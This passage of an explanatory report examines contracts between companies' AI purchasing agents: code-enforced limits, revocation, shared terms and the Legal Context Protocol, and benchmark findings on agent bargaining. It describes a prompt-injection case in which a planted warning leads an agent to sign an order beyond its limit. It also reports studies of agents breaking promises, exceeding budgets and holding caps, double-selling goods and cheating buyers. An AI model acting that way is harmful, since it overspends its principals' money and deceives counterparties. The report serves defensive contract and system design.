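From this, Calder would learn which company stood behind an order and which officer had approved the agent's powers. Calder would not learn how much of a monthly limit the agent had used, because the credential is fixed when issued and the running total changes with each purchase. A separate system must keep that total, and GLEIF lists five candidates to run it, including the buyer's bank and the buyer itself. The credential is still a proposal, without a settled format or a standard way for payment providers to check it. GLEIF has an interest in its adoption, since the scheme builds on GLEIF's own identifiers. Northway and Calder already know each other, so they can get much of the benefit from a signed annex that records each key, the company behind it and its limits.

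### Refusing requests outside the contract

The relationship contracts that Blycha and colleagues proposed would let software enforce such an annex. With a head agreement and narrower contracts beneath it, Northway could not raise one agent's limit from $5,000 to $50,000 for use outside Northway until the companies signed a contract for that agent.

A program separate from the model would check each agent's requests against two sets of rules, one shared by both companies and one internal to the agent's owner. If the shared contract allows Northway's agent to order processor time, but the agent asks Calder for a list of Calder's other customers, the program would refuse the request as outside the contract and log the refusal against the responsible company. A request that the contract allows but Northway's internal rules do not would go to a person at Northway, who could approve it. Calder's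 own program would also apply the shared rules, so if one company's check failed, the other's could still stop the request.

Blycha and colleagues accept that such rules cover only what someone thought to write down. A spending cap and a list of approved suppliers would not stop an agent from misleading a customer about a price. The parties can ask a person or a designated model to judge whether an act meets vaguer duties, such as honesty, before it goes ahead, though that makes the result less predictable. If the parties run different checking software, the written terms prevail, and they compare their records afterwards.

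### The $12,000 order

Suppose Northway's agent has a limit of $5,000 per order, written into the model's instructions. The agent reads a freight listing in which a fraudster has planted a false warning that computing suppliers are about to run out of capacity. It then signs a $12,000 order with Calder for processor time, using a genuine key from the list.

If the annex shows the $5,000 limit, Calder's server compares the order with it, refuses the order and returns an error, and Northway loses nothing. If Calder fails to check and reserves the processor time anyway, Calder should bear the cost, because it had the limit and could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority for more. The agreement would produce this result if it said that an order that fails the agreed procedure binds nobody until a person at Northway confirms it.

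If the limit exists only in Northway's instructions, Calder receives an order from a regular customer, with a valid key. As with the order for 1,200 minutes, Northway probably has to pay the $12,000 unless the law of mistake, a clause on errors or an argument from agency law relieves it.

Northway could have prevented both versions by keeping the signing key in separate code that enforces a limit. That code would have rejected the model's request to sign a $12,000 transaction. GLEIF describes a product of this kind from the security company Terminal 3, which treats any model as untrusted and lets only a separate, hardware-protected system sign transactions.

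The fraudster could also have persuaded the agent to place three orders of $4,000. Each would fall within a $5,000 limit, whether or not Calder could see that limit. The annex therefore needs a daily limit as well, say $8,000, which would stop the third order. Calder can count only the orders it receives, so Northway must keep its own total across all its suppliers.

If the contract shows how much Northway's agent can spend, Calder's agent may quote accordingly. Blycha and colleagues would keep internal limits private and have the contract confirm only that they exist. They also suggest that cryptography could one day prove that an order is below a limit without disclosing the figure. More simply, Northway can publish a limit of $5,000 in the annex and set its own code to stop at $1,000.

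### Revocation

Northway discovers the trick and withdraws the agent's authority. Calder may not know this yet, and the law often protects a trader in Calder's position. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a man let a trader believe that his wife could buy on his behalf. He became insane, which ended her actual authority, but he still had to pay for what she then bought because the trader had no notice of this. If a court applied the same reasoning to software, Northway would remain liable for the agent's orders until Calder learned of the withdrawal.

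Expiry dates shorten that period. If each credential lasts an hour, Calder will stop accepting it within the hour even if Northway's notice never arrives. Northway's agent normally places about 700 orders an hour with Calder at $1.90 each, or about $1,300 in total. A rogue agent that spent $5,000 on every order could commit $3.5 million before the credential expired, but Calder counts orders against the daily total, which would limit the agent to $8,000. Shorter credentials require more checking, and GLEIF has left two questions for further work, how old the evidence of authority may be and who bears the loss in the meantime.

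Northway and Calder can settle both points in their contract. A revocation could take effect when it reaches a named address at Calder, or a minute later if Calder needs time to act. Orders that Calder accepted before then would bind Northway, and later orders would bind nobody. This timing also fits the rule for stolen keys. The clause should add that a revocation does not cancel deals already made. Otherwise, Calder could end up in a dispute over a van already on its way.

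Switching an agent off completely can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. In a snowstorm, Northway might prefer to cut its agent's limit to $50 an order and keep the lorries moving. Blycha and colleagues provide for narrowing an agent's scope instead of revoking its authority, with notice and repair periods that the parties agree beforehand.

### Updates and copies

An agent can keep its key while the software behind it changes. If the annex names version 4.2 of the software and the vendor replaces it overnight, Northway has broken its warranty without knowing. If the annex names only the key, Calder will keep accepting orders from an agent that may now behave differently. GLEIF suggests giving the agent a permanent identifier with a changing record attached, which would show the period for which the company authorised each configuration. Proving that the running software is the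 authorised version remains an open problem.

Limits outside the model should survive an update better than limits in its instructions. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, who put the same fixed rules around ten models from five vendors. The rules reduced the spread in the models' refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9, and every model became more accurate about what to refuse. The models were answering questions written by language models, not placing orders, so the result is only indirect support for putting spending limits in code. The master agreement could still require notice of a major update and a lower limit for the first thousand orders afterwards. Northway would then need its vendor to promise the same notice.

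Agents can also start other agents. Northway's booking agent might create ten helpers to compare prices and let each place orders. A human agent generally can't delegate its powers without the principal's permission, but this rule doesn't apply directly to software that is not a legal agent. A security draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, also warns that limits can weaken or change as one agent passes instructions to the next.

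AP2's current version does not cover delegation between shopping agents, and GLEIF has not decided whether an agent's credential should allow it. Blycha and colleagues propose that the owner decide in advance whether an agent may create helpers, how many, and for what purpose. Each helper would get a credential derived from its creator's, with no greater powers, and revoking the creator's credential would also cancel all its helpers' credentials.

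Limits on each helper are not enough, since ten helpers with $5,000 each could spend $50,000. The master agreement should let Calder refuse any key that does not trace back to one in the annex. Every helper's orders should also count against the listed key's daily total, so that all ten share the same $8,000.

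## How shared terms become part of each transaction

The annex of keys and limits protects Northway only if the master agreement that contains it applies to the order in dispute. Northway and Calder can ensure this by signing one framework agreement for all their later deals. But Northway's agents may also buy fuel, tyres and weather data from hundreds of other firms, and signing a framework with each would be slow and expensive.

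### Signing, joining and adhering

If 1,000 firms all wanted to trade with one another under signed frameworks, they would need 499,500 agreements, one for each pair. At $20,000 each, negotiating them would cost about $10 billion. If each firm instead accepted one shared text, 1,000 acceptances would be enough. The real saving would be smaller, because few firms trade with all 999 others.

Parties can share terms by joining a platform whose rules bind each user to every other user. English law accepted this arrangement in *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), where yacht owners who entered a regatta had each promised the organising club to follow its rules. When one yacht sank another, the House of Lords held that the owners had also made a contract with each other. The owner at fault had to pay for all the damage, as the rules provided, and could not rely on a lower limit in a statute. Calder could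 make the same argument against another user, but would be safer if the platform's rules expressly let users enforce them against one another.

The drawback is that the platform controls the text. *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, says that platforms usually post their terms without negotiating them and reserve the right to change them unilaterally. It cites Twitter's abrupt changes in 2023 to the terms under which other companies' software could use its service. An EU regulation in effect since 2020 requires at least fifteen days' notice of changes and voids changes made without it, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation. The United States has no general equivalent.

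ISDA's protocols let firms adopt a shared text by letter, without a platform. ISDA has used them since 1998. For example, older ISDA booklets referred to concepts that its 2002 master agreement had dropped, so the protocol for that agreement provided standard corrections in eighteen annexes. Each firm paid $500 and named in its letter the annexes it wanted, and an annex applied only between two firms that had both chosen it (ISDA, 2003). ISDA updated the list of members daily, so a firm could check whether a trading partner had joined. Firms could not alter the letter's standard wording, though any two could agree on different terms between themselves. A firm could withdraw from future pairings while the protocol was open, but it could not undo amendments already made. Each legal entity had to send its own letter, which would suit a group like Northway's, where it matters which subsidiary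 is bound.

That protocol only amended master agreements that firms signed separately, so each pair of firms that traded still needed one. For AI agents, the adherence letter itself could create the master agreement between any two signatories. The protocol would then need a gap-filling rule for choices that don't match. If Northway chose English law and Calder chose New York law, for example, ISDA's matching rule would leave them with no agreed term. Platforms can use adherence letters too. CLS (2023), a company that processes currency trades, uses them in the protocol for one of its confirmation services.

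| | Framework signed by two companies | Platform terms | Adherence protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 1,000 firms need to cover every pair | 499,500 agreements | 1,000 acceptances | 1,000 letters |
| Who can change the terms | The two companies together | Usually the platform alone | Firms that join a new protocol, as between themselves |
| Which deals the terms cover | All deals between the two | Deals on the platform | Covered deals between firms that have joined |
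| Main weakness for Northway | Cost, if it has many suppliers | It has little say over the text | It gets nothing until its supplier joins too |

Northway and Calder make a million deals a month, which is enough to justify their own framework. A protocol would be better for Northway's smaller suppliers if an organisation existed to run one.

### The Legal Context Protocol

When Northway's agent buys from a supplier that has signed nothing, it has to find the supplier's terms and keep proof of them, which is hard on most websites. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026) notes that legal terms have no standard location, so they may be in a footer link, in a PDF several clicks away or nowhere. The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched the protocol on 24 June 2026 to fix this.

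In its draft form, set out in Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the protocol has only one compulsory part, a small file at a fixed place on the seller's web server. The file gives the address of the seller's terms. Everything else is optional, including the fingerprint that makes the terms provable. If Calder used that option, the $1.90 purchase would go like this:

1. Calder publishes the file. Its terms must be a separate document to download, such as a PDF or a text file, because a web page can look different to each visitor.
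2. Northway's agent asks for twelve minutes of processor time. Calder's server quotes $1.90 and, along with the price, a fingerprint of the terms.
3. The agent downloads the terms and computes their fingerprint itself.
4. The agent compares the two fingerprints and stops the purchase if they differ.
5. If they match, the agent saves a copy of the terms and pays. The fingerprint goes into the record of the payment, and Calder's receipt repeats it.

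The fingerprint comes from SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to create a different document with the same string.

The timing of the check matters because an agent may reuse Calder's published file for up to 24 hours, and Calder could change its terms in that time. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that may hold interests in the networks it covers, points out that quoting the fingerprint before payment solves this problem. Quoting it then also stops a seller from later claiming that other terms applied.

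Suppose the answer arrives an hour late. Northway's copy of the terms includes a refund for any delay over ten minutes, but Calder produces a copy with no refund. An arbitrator can compute the SHA-256 hash of each file and compare it with the fingerprint in the payment record. At most one will match. The check takes an ordinary computer less than a second, and the arbitrator doesn't have to trust either company's records.

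The check works only if someone has kept the exact file. If a clerk opens the PDF and saves it again, the software may update a hidden date, which changes the fingerprint even though every word is the same. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the fingerprint, either. For confidential deals, Legal Context Protocol's *Private and Custom Terms* lets the seller offer the document through a private link that expires within minutes. If Northway then loses its copy, it has to rely on Calder to produce one.

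For larger commitments, the buyer can also sign the fingerprint. In an example in Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a purchasing agent considers a $25,000 annual commitment, but its company lets it sign alone only up to $10,000. The software stops until a person has read and approved the terms, and then the agent signs. This halt comes from the buyer's own policy and doesn't happen if the buyer sets no limit, although PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) credits the protocol with halting high-value purchases.

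### What a fingerprint leaves open

The Legal Context Protocol only proves which agreement the parties would be arguing about in a dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the protocol does not standardise terms, advise anyone on them or block a deal, and that it "does not make an agreement enforceable".

A matching fingerprint shows which document Calder offered, but not that Northway consented to it. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding authority settles whether a company is bound when its agent merely goes ahead after finding published terms. A signature is stronger evidence of consent, but it does not show that the agent had authority to sign. Northway and Calder's master agreement would settle that through its clause tying each key to a company and a limit, but an agent buying from a stranger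 has no such clause.

Proof of the agreed terms can also help a party that benefits from a mistake. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack describes a manufacturer whose purchasing agent, through a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer cover its suppliers' legal claims, even those the suppliers caused. Over one weekend the agent completes 12,000 deals with hundreds of suppliers. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices, which may ratify the deals (confirm them by taking their benefits). McCormack uses the example to argue for a clear record, which would shorten the dispute but also give every supplier good proof of the clause.

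### When two agents present different terms

The protocol is designed for a seller that offers terms and a buyer that accepts them, refuses them or asks a person. But business buyers often send their own terms, and lawyers call the resulting conflict the battle of the forms. If Northway's order carries one fingerprint and Calder's quote another, each company can prove which terms it presented, but not that those terms govern the transaction.

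For sales of goods, the American rule is section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state except Louisiana has adopted in some form. Suppose Calder offers Northway forty surplus laptops and allows 90 days for complaints about defects, and Northway's agent accepts on terms that allow a year. Under section 2-207, a definite acceptance makes a contract even if it adds to or changes the offer, unless the acceptance is expressly conditional on the other side agreeing to the changes. Between merchants, an added term becomes part of the contract unless the offer ruled out additions, the term would materially alter the deal, or the other side objects within a reasonable time.

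The section is less clear about terms that contradict each other, as the two periods for complaints do. Most courts strike out both and apply the code's gap-filling rule. In *Northrop v Litronic* (1994), the seller's terms included a 90-day warranty and the buyer's included a warranty with no time limit. A federal appeals court discarded both and gave the buyer a reasonable time, which had not run out when the buyer returned the defective circuit boards months later.

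Northway and Calder might each program their agents to deal "only on our terms". The agents' messages then form no contract, but the companies still deliver and pay, and their conduct creates one under section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code. That contract consists of the terms on which both documents agree, plus the Code's gap-filling rules. If only Calder's terms cap its liability, the cap is not part of the contract, and Calder could face a claim for a day's lost freight when it thought it risked $1.90.

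Processor time and space on a van are services, so section 2-207 does not govern most of what Northway and Calder trade. Courts would often apply an older common-law rule, under which a reply that changes the terms is a new offer and the other side accepts it by performing. The terms in the last document sent before performance therefore tend to apply. A programmer could exploit this rule by making an agent send its terms again after every acceptance.

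An order-of-precedence clause settles which terms apply. Northway and Calder would agree that the master agreement governs every deal between them, that a confirmation prevails only on a closed list of items, and that any other terms their systems send, publish or link to have no effect. Both companies can then point their published files to the master agreement, so that the same fingerprint appears on an order for computing and an order for a van. Under the Legal Context Protocol, a link in a particular deal replaces the published one, so a mistaken or dishonest agent could easily introduce other terms. Each server should therefore refuse any deal with the wrong fingerprint. If one gets through, the clause would still make the master agreement govern it.

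The clause binds only those who accepted it. FBT Gibbons describes deals in which the shop's terms, the platform's rules and the payment processor's contract conflict, so the main dispute is over which contract covers a particular failure. Other documents may also have precedence clauses. ISDA's *Terms and Conditions* for its website, for example, provide that they prevail over any ISDA protocol. If Northway and Calder also use a platform whose rules provide that they override its users' own agreements, a court may have to decide which clause prevails. The master agreement can reduce this risk by letting the platform's rules govern each company's dealings with the platform, but barring either company from relying on them against the other.

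### Terms that change, and terms that manipulate

Sellers revise their terms, sometimes between two purchases a minute apart. Under Legal Context Protocol's *Level 2*, the fingerprint in the receipt determines which version governs, so a deal made under version 3 stays under version 3 after the seller publishes version 4. Northway's agent can tell at once from a different fingerprint that Calder's terms have changed, but not whether Calder corrected a spelling mistake or removed the refund.

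The agent could read the new text, but a seller can plant instructions in it, much as the fraudster planted a false warning in the freight listing. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this attack, called prompt injection, and treats every model as a potential attacker. A seller can also, less noticeably, change one obligation in terms that otherwise look like ordinary boilerplate, with familiar headings and the usual length.

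Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* recommends that a separate program make the decision by comparing fixed entries, such as the jurisdiction and the amount, with the buyer's limits. The wording of the terms should never directly determine the decision. This is a good defence against planted instructions. The document also suggests that these limits will catch disguised terms, which is too optimistic because the entries in Legal Context Protocol's *Schema* include the dispute method and contact details but not who bears which losses. The clause in McCormack's example would pass every check if the seller named an approved jurisdiction and the price was low.

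American contract law offers some help afterwards. Under section 211 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a term in a standard form is not part of the agreement if the party that wrote it had reason to believe the other side would not have agreed had it known about the term. Courts have applied the rule mostly in insurance disputes, and to use it Northway would have to discover the clause and then litigate.

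It would be safer for Northway's agent to accept only fingerprints of documents that a person at Northway has read. Any new fingerprint would go to that person, and the approval should apply only to the exact file on the screen, so that the agent cannot show one document and sign another. Each version needs to be read only once, however many deals use it. But if three hundred suppliers each revised their terms four times a year, Northway would have 1,200 documents to read a year, compared with one if they all used a shared text that its publisher revised annually.

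### Why standard terms spread, and then stick

Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner explained why firms use shared terms in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997). A clause that many firms have used is cheaper to draft and safer to rely on, because lawyers know it and courts may have interpreted it. If firms expect others to keep using it, they can also expect courts to clarify it further and advisers to stay familiar with it. A firm may therefore reasonably choose a widely used clause over a better one that few others use.

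The same reasoning holds back a new standard, since the first firms to join gain little until others follow. When ISDA (2020) was preparing a protocol for contracts based on LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that was about to disappear, it warned that firms might wait to see how widely others used the new terms before joining. It therefore let firms sign privately beforehand, so that the market would see a long list of members on launch day. Regulators also pressed firms to join.

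Even so, many firms joined the protocol late. O'Malia's *Countdown to New Fallbacks* (2021) counted more than 5,900 members less than two weeks before the terms took effect. Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective* put the figure at over 12,000 on the day they did, and ISDA listed 16,339 in March 2025. The deadline seems to have mattered a great deal, because a firm that did nothing risked holding contracts with no usable interest rate.

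Trade between AI agents has no such deadline. Four Pillars expects the Legal Context Protocol to benefit from its very low cost and the lack of a direct rival, but notes that nobody penalises a seller for ignoring it and that it becomes useful only when a dispute arises. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle, but not OpenAI, Stripe or Coinbase, which control important payment and shopping protocols and could add their own way of recording terms.

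Once a shared term is widely used, its flaws can be hard to fix. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), by Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, describes one case, drawing on more than a thousand government bond contracts and interviews with the lawyers who write them. Many of these bonds contain a *pari passu* clause, a promise that the debt will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. In 2000 a Brussels court read the clause in a way that let a creditor who had refused a debt restructuring block Peru's payments to the creditors who had accepted it. Most specialists thought the court was wrong, yet for years lawyers kept copying the clause into new bonds with little attempt to clarify it. Gulati and Scott blame the economics of large law firms, which depend on completing many similar deals quickly. No single lawyer had much to gain from delaying a deal to repair a clause that everyone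 else was using. In 2012 American courts applied a similar reading to Argentina, barring it from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid those who had refused its restructuring. Argentina defaulted in 2014.

That year the International Capital Market Association, a trade body for the bond market, published a clearer clause. Individual drafters had not replaced the old wording on their own, but most new international government bonds soon used the association's clause or something close to it. The old bonds, some with decades to run, kept the old wording. Change can be just as slow in ISDA's own market. In 2011 ISDA published a replacement for its 2002 definitions for derivatives on shares, but few firms adopted it and the 2002 text stayed in use. According to Disruption Banking's *ISDA 2025* (2025), ISDA opened another protocol in October 2025 to move existing agreements to a new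 edition of the 2002 text, and gave firms a year before the change took effect.

AI agents could make standard terms harder to correct. Fixing even one sentence changes a document's fingerprint, so if buyers' software accepts only approved fingerprints, it will refuse the corrected version until a person approves it. The first seller to correct its terms loses sales. A shared standard therefore needs a planned overlap of, say, three months when servers accept both versions, and a fixed date after which they accept only the new one.

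Courts have barely tested clauses on liability for agents' mistakes, and the most developed text, from the European Law Institute, is still a draft. If thousands of firms copy an early clause that turns out badly, each will have a reason to keep it until the others change theirs. The first standard should therefore name the body that will revise it and set a date for the first revision, and each member should agree in advance to adopt the revision or leave. Northway and Calder could replace a bad clause faster than holders of thirty-year bonds, because their deals last only seconds or days. A corrected clause would govern almost all their trade within a week.

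## How AI agents behave when they bargain and keep contracts

Northway and Calder could write a clause against almost any failure, so it helps to know which failures are common. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents into simulated markets, and in one case a real one, and counted what went wrong. A contract can prevent a failure by requiring both companies' software to refuse certain orders, set in advance what the failure will cost, or let a party cancel the deal and get its money back.

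### Keeping a promise

When companies trade on credit, one side performs first and relies on the other's promise to perform later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents keep such promises and whether contracts help.

The CT-Bench benchmark is a game in which two players, Red and Blue, try to cross a board of sixteen squares from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with fourteen red chips and Blue with fourteen blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and otherwise scores nothing. If Red's route crosses blue squares, Red needs Blue's help. In the main version of the game, players can only promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, and nothing enforces those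 promises. Without contracts, the agents failed to honour 32% of them, either because they refused or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small open model.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move. The contract in code lists squares and which agent will provide the chip for each. A separate language model drafts it from the negotiation, both agents accept it, and the game moves the chips automatically. An agent that lacks a promised chip scores zero. The natural-language contract is the whole conversation, which the separate model rereads before each move to decide whether the contract covers that move. Under the points contract, each agent can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

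| Form of contract | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both agents finished | Unequal boards where both beat going alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Code, covering squares | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Natural language | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |

Only the contract in code made a clear difference to the joint score, and the gain came from the agents that had cooperated badly. Qwen-3-30B rose from 52% of the best joint score to 82%, while Llama Maverick stayed at 97%. In a second version of the game, the agents swapped chips on the spot instead of making promises, and the contract in code raised the average only from 81% to 84%. Northway therefore needs a contract least for a $1.90 purchase that it pays for in advance, and most for a month of deliveries on credit.

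The natural-language contract did worst on boards where each agent needed the other. Both agents finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% with no contract at all. Misinterpretation doesn't explain the result, since the model that interpreted the contracts made three errors in 1,155 approved moves. The agents also used about as many covered squares as they did under the contract in code. But they agreed to only half as many extra trades, and when they turned one down they cited the contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the contract in code. They seem to have treated a loose agreement as if it had settled everything. This is a good reason for Northway and Calder to put quantities and dates in fixed fields that software can read, and to keep prose for the clauses that people will interpret.

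### Why unequal bargains went badly

On half of the 80 boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not, but a bargain could usually make both better off. For example, suppose Red can finish by the shortest route using six of its sixteen chips, which leaves it with 70 points, and Blue needs two red chips. If Red supplies them, Red's score drops to 60 and Blue's rises from 0 to 80. If Blue then gives Red 15 points, Red has 75 and Blue has 65. Without a contract, no pair of agents did better than going alone on any of these boards, and with contracts, pairs did so in only 6% to 10% of games.

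The contract in code mostly helped Blue, the weaker side, whose average score rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red had to work out the terms and the new route they would open at the same time, and that the models fell back on an even split instead. In 49% of the code contracts on unequal boards, each agent covered the same number of squares. Points contracts were often one-sided, and on 39% of unequal boards only one agent was promised anything. When GPT-4.1 played Red, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points if it could see Blue's position and chips, and 5.1 if it could not.

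During a snowstorm, Northway is in Blue's position because it needs processor time immediately and Calder has other customers. Northway's agent might get an even split or give away far too much. The companies can address this problem by agreeing on a rate for urgent capacity before a storm.

The results come from six models released in 2025, most of which have successors. Each model played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board, and no agent had a reputation to protect in the next game. Two companies that trade every day have more reason to keep their promises, so the 32% is a poor guide to how often Calder would break a promise.

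### Limits on what an agent consumes

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the word "contract" for the limits a company sets on its own agent. Its opening example is an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. The contract has seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the work. Every contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, and these labels would also be useful for Calder's computing jobs.

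In the main experiment, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. Under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and at most three rounds, the pair used 90% fewer tokens than a pair with no token budget and up to six rounds. It solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without the contract. Ye and Tan report that this difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of seven points.

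A second experiment divided a budget among three agents, under the rule that their shares could not add up to more than the whole. A daily spending limit shared by all of an agent's helpers works on the same principle. The rule held in all 50 trials, but one agent with a 40,000-token share used 56,000 tokens before the software stopped it. The software can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not shorten the current one.

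Calder's check of each order against the agreed limit works only when the order states a price. When computing is sold by usage, a job may pass its limit before anyone can measure the usage, so the master agreement needs a price for the overrun as well as a limit. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash models, which Google has since replaced, but a better model would face the same delay in counting tokens because the delay comes from how providers report usage.

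### Newer models keep to a price limit

In 2025 tests, AI agents sometimes broke their own price limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real products such as cars, electronics and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller. They gave the buyer one of five budgets and the seller an estimated wholesale cost, and told each side to refuse any deal that broke its limit. Depending on the model, buyers went over budget in 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases, and sellers accepted less than cost in 0.31% (o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B). Some buyers with large budgets told the seller how much they had, and then paid more than the list price.

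All nine models are now old, and newer ones largely avoid this problem in single bargains. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated opponent whose secret limit the researchers knew. In a third of the negotiations, no price was within both sides' limits. The opponent never broke its own limit, so any deal meant that the agent had broken its own. Twelve of the models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in its 600 negotiations of this kind. Other serious breaches, such as invalid moves or offers beyond the limit, occurred in at most about 2% of any model's negotiations.

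An agent that behaves well in one negotiation may still break rules in a market. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies whose rules included a cap on how much of an asset a trader could hold. Under one of three settings for the agent's intent, GPT-5.4 broke the cap in 2% of the runs in which it acted, while its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, did so in 92%. Under the other two settings, GPT-5.4-mini never broke it. These results are further evidence for enforcing such limits in code outside the model.

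A limit also doesn't stop an agent from wasting money below it. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark built on a game of auctions and bluffing, several models raised their own bids when nobody had bid against them. DeepSeek-V3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds as the only bidder. Three models raised their own bids this way in more than 74% of rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in under 7%. The simple coded programs in the same games never overbid. Northway could prevent this with one line of code that bars its agent from raising an offer unless Calder has refused the last one.

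### The same goods sold twice

Agents do worse when they have to keep track of promises across many deals. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 days, using goods and prices from eBay. It then copied each market, put the model under test in control of 20 agents, and ran the copy for another week. It tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three markets and under three kinds of instruction.

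All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total, even under ordinary instructions to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, the number rose to 107. Part of the increase came from agents making more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457. Attempts per hundred deals rose from about 4.9 to 5.6.

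The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the agents had to remember what they had sold. Northway and Calder can prevent most double selling by reserving what they sell. If Calder's server sets aside twelve minutes of processor time before it confirms an order, Calder's agent cannot sell those minutes again. If a reservation fails anyway, the remedy is to cancel the deal and refund the buyer automatically.

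Agents also confirmed deliveries too early. In the market that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran, Wang and colleagues counted 321 premature confirmations that went through in 30 days. A confirmation often triggers payment, so the master agreement should make it valid only after the delivery time and with evidence, such as a scan of the crate.

The third kind of instruction told agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they did not own. The platform recorded some deals as completed although the item was missing or in worse condition than claimed. Such deals rose from 15.4% to 33.4% of the tested sellers' total. For GPT-5.4 the share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for the newer GPT-5.5 it rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results as if every inspection had revealed the truth and the buyer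 had refused the goods. On that assumption, cheating earned $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 for ordinary trading. Real inspections miss things, so the true gain would be larger, but a right to inspect before payment looks like a strong defence. Inspection is easy for a crate of drives and harder to arrange for computing, where Northway may not know for hours that an answer is wrong.

### Paying more to a better bargainer

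The newest models in these studies almost always reach a deal when one is possible, but they differ widely in how good a deal they get. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the available gain each agent won, where the available gain is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%, GPT-5.5 won 61% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro won 52%. GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for reference, won 19%, less than half the share won by a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room at every turn.

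A real market showed the same pattern. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models sell their belongings and buy from colleagues, with a budget of $100 each. Nobody approved individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, about half of the employees had Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

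The people with the weaker agent did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic was testing its own models, both of which it has since replaced. But the gap between strong and weak agents is likely to persist, because companies will keep choosing cheaper models for small purchases.

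Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more when they faced a strong seller. If Northway places half of the million monthly orders at $1.90 each, it spends $950,000 a month, and a 2% overpayment would cost it $19,000 without any single order looking wrong. The companies can prevent the loss by setting ordinary prices in the master agreement, with a price list or a formula, and leaving the agents to settle quantities and times. If they want the agents to negotiate prices, comparing Northway's prices each month with those Calder charges other customers would at least reveal a gap.

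All 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested won less money from opponents whose messages honestly signalled their attitude than from opponents who revealed little. The models seemed to concede too much in reply to friendly wording, so Northway and Calder lose nothing by limiting their agents to structured offers without chat.

### First offers and false claims

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, and businesses' agents answered them. Every model took the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5, which Bansal and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning. A supplier could therefore win orders by replying first,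 even with a worse offer. A master agreement cannot make Northway's agent compare suppliers, but Northway can set a short waiting period in its own software and require a minimum number of quotes for large orders.

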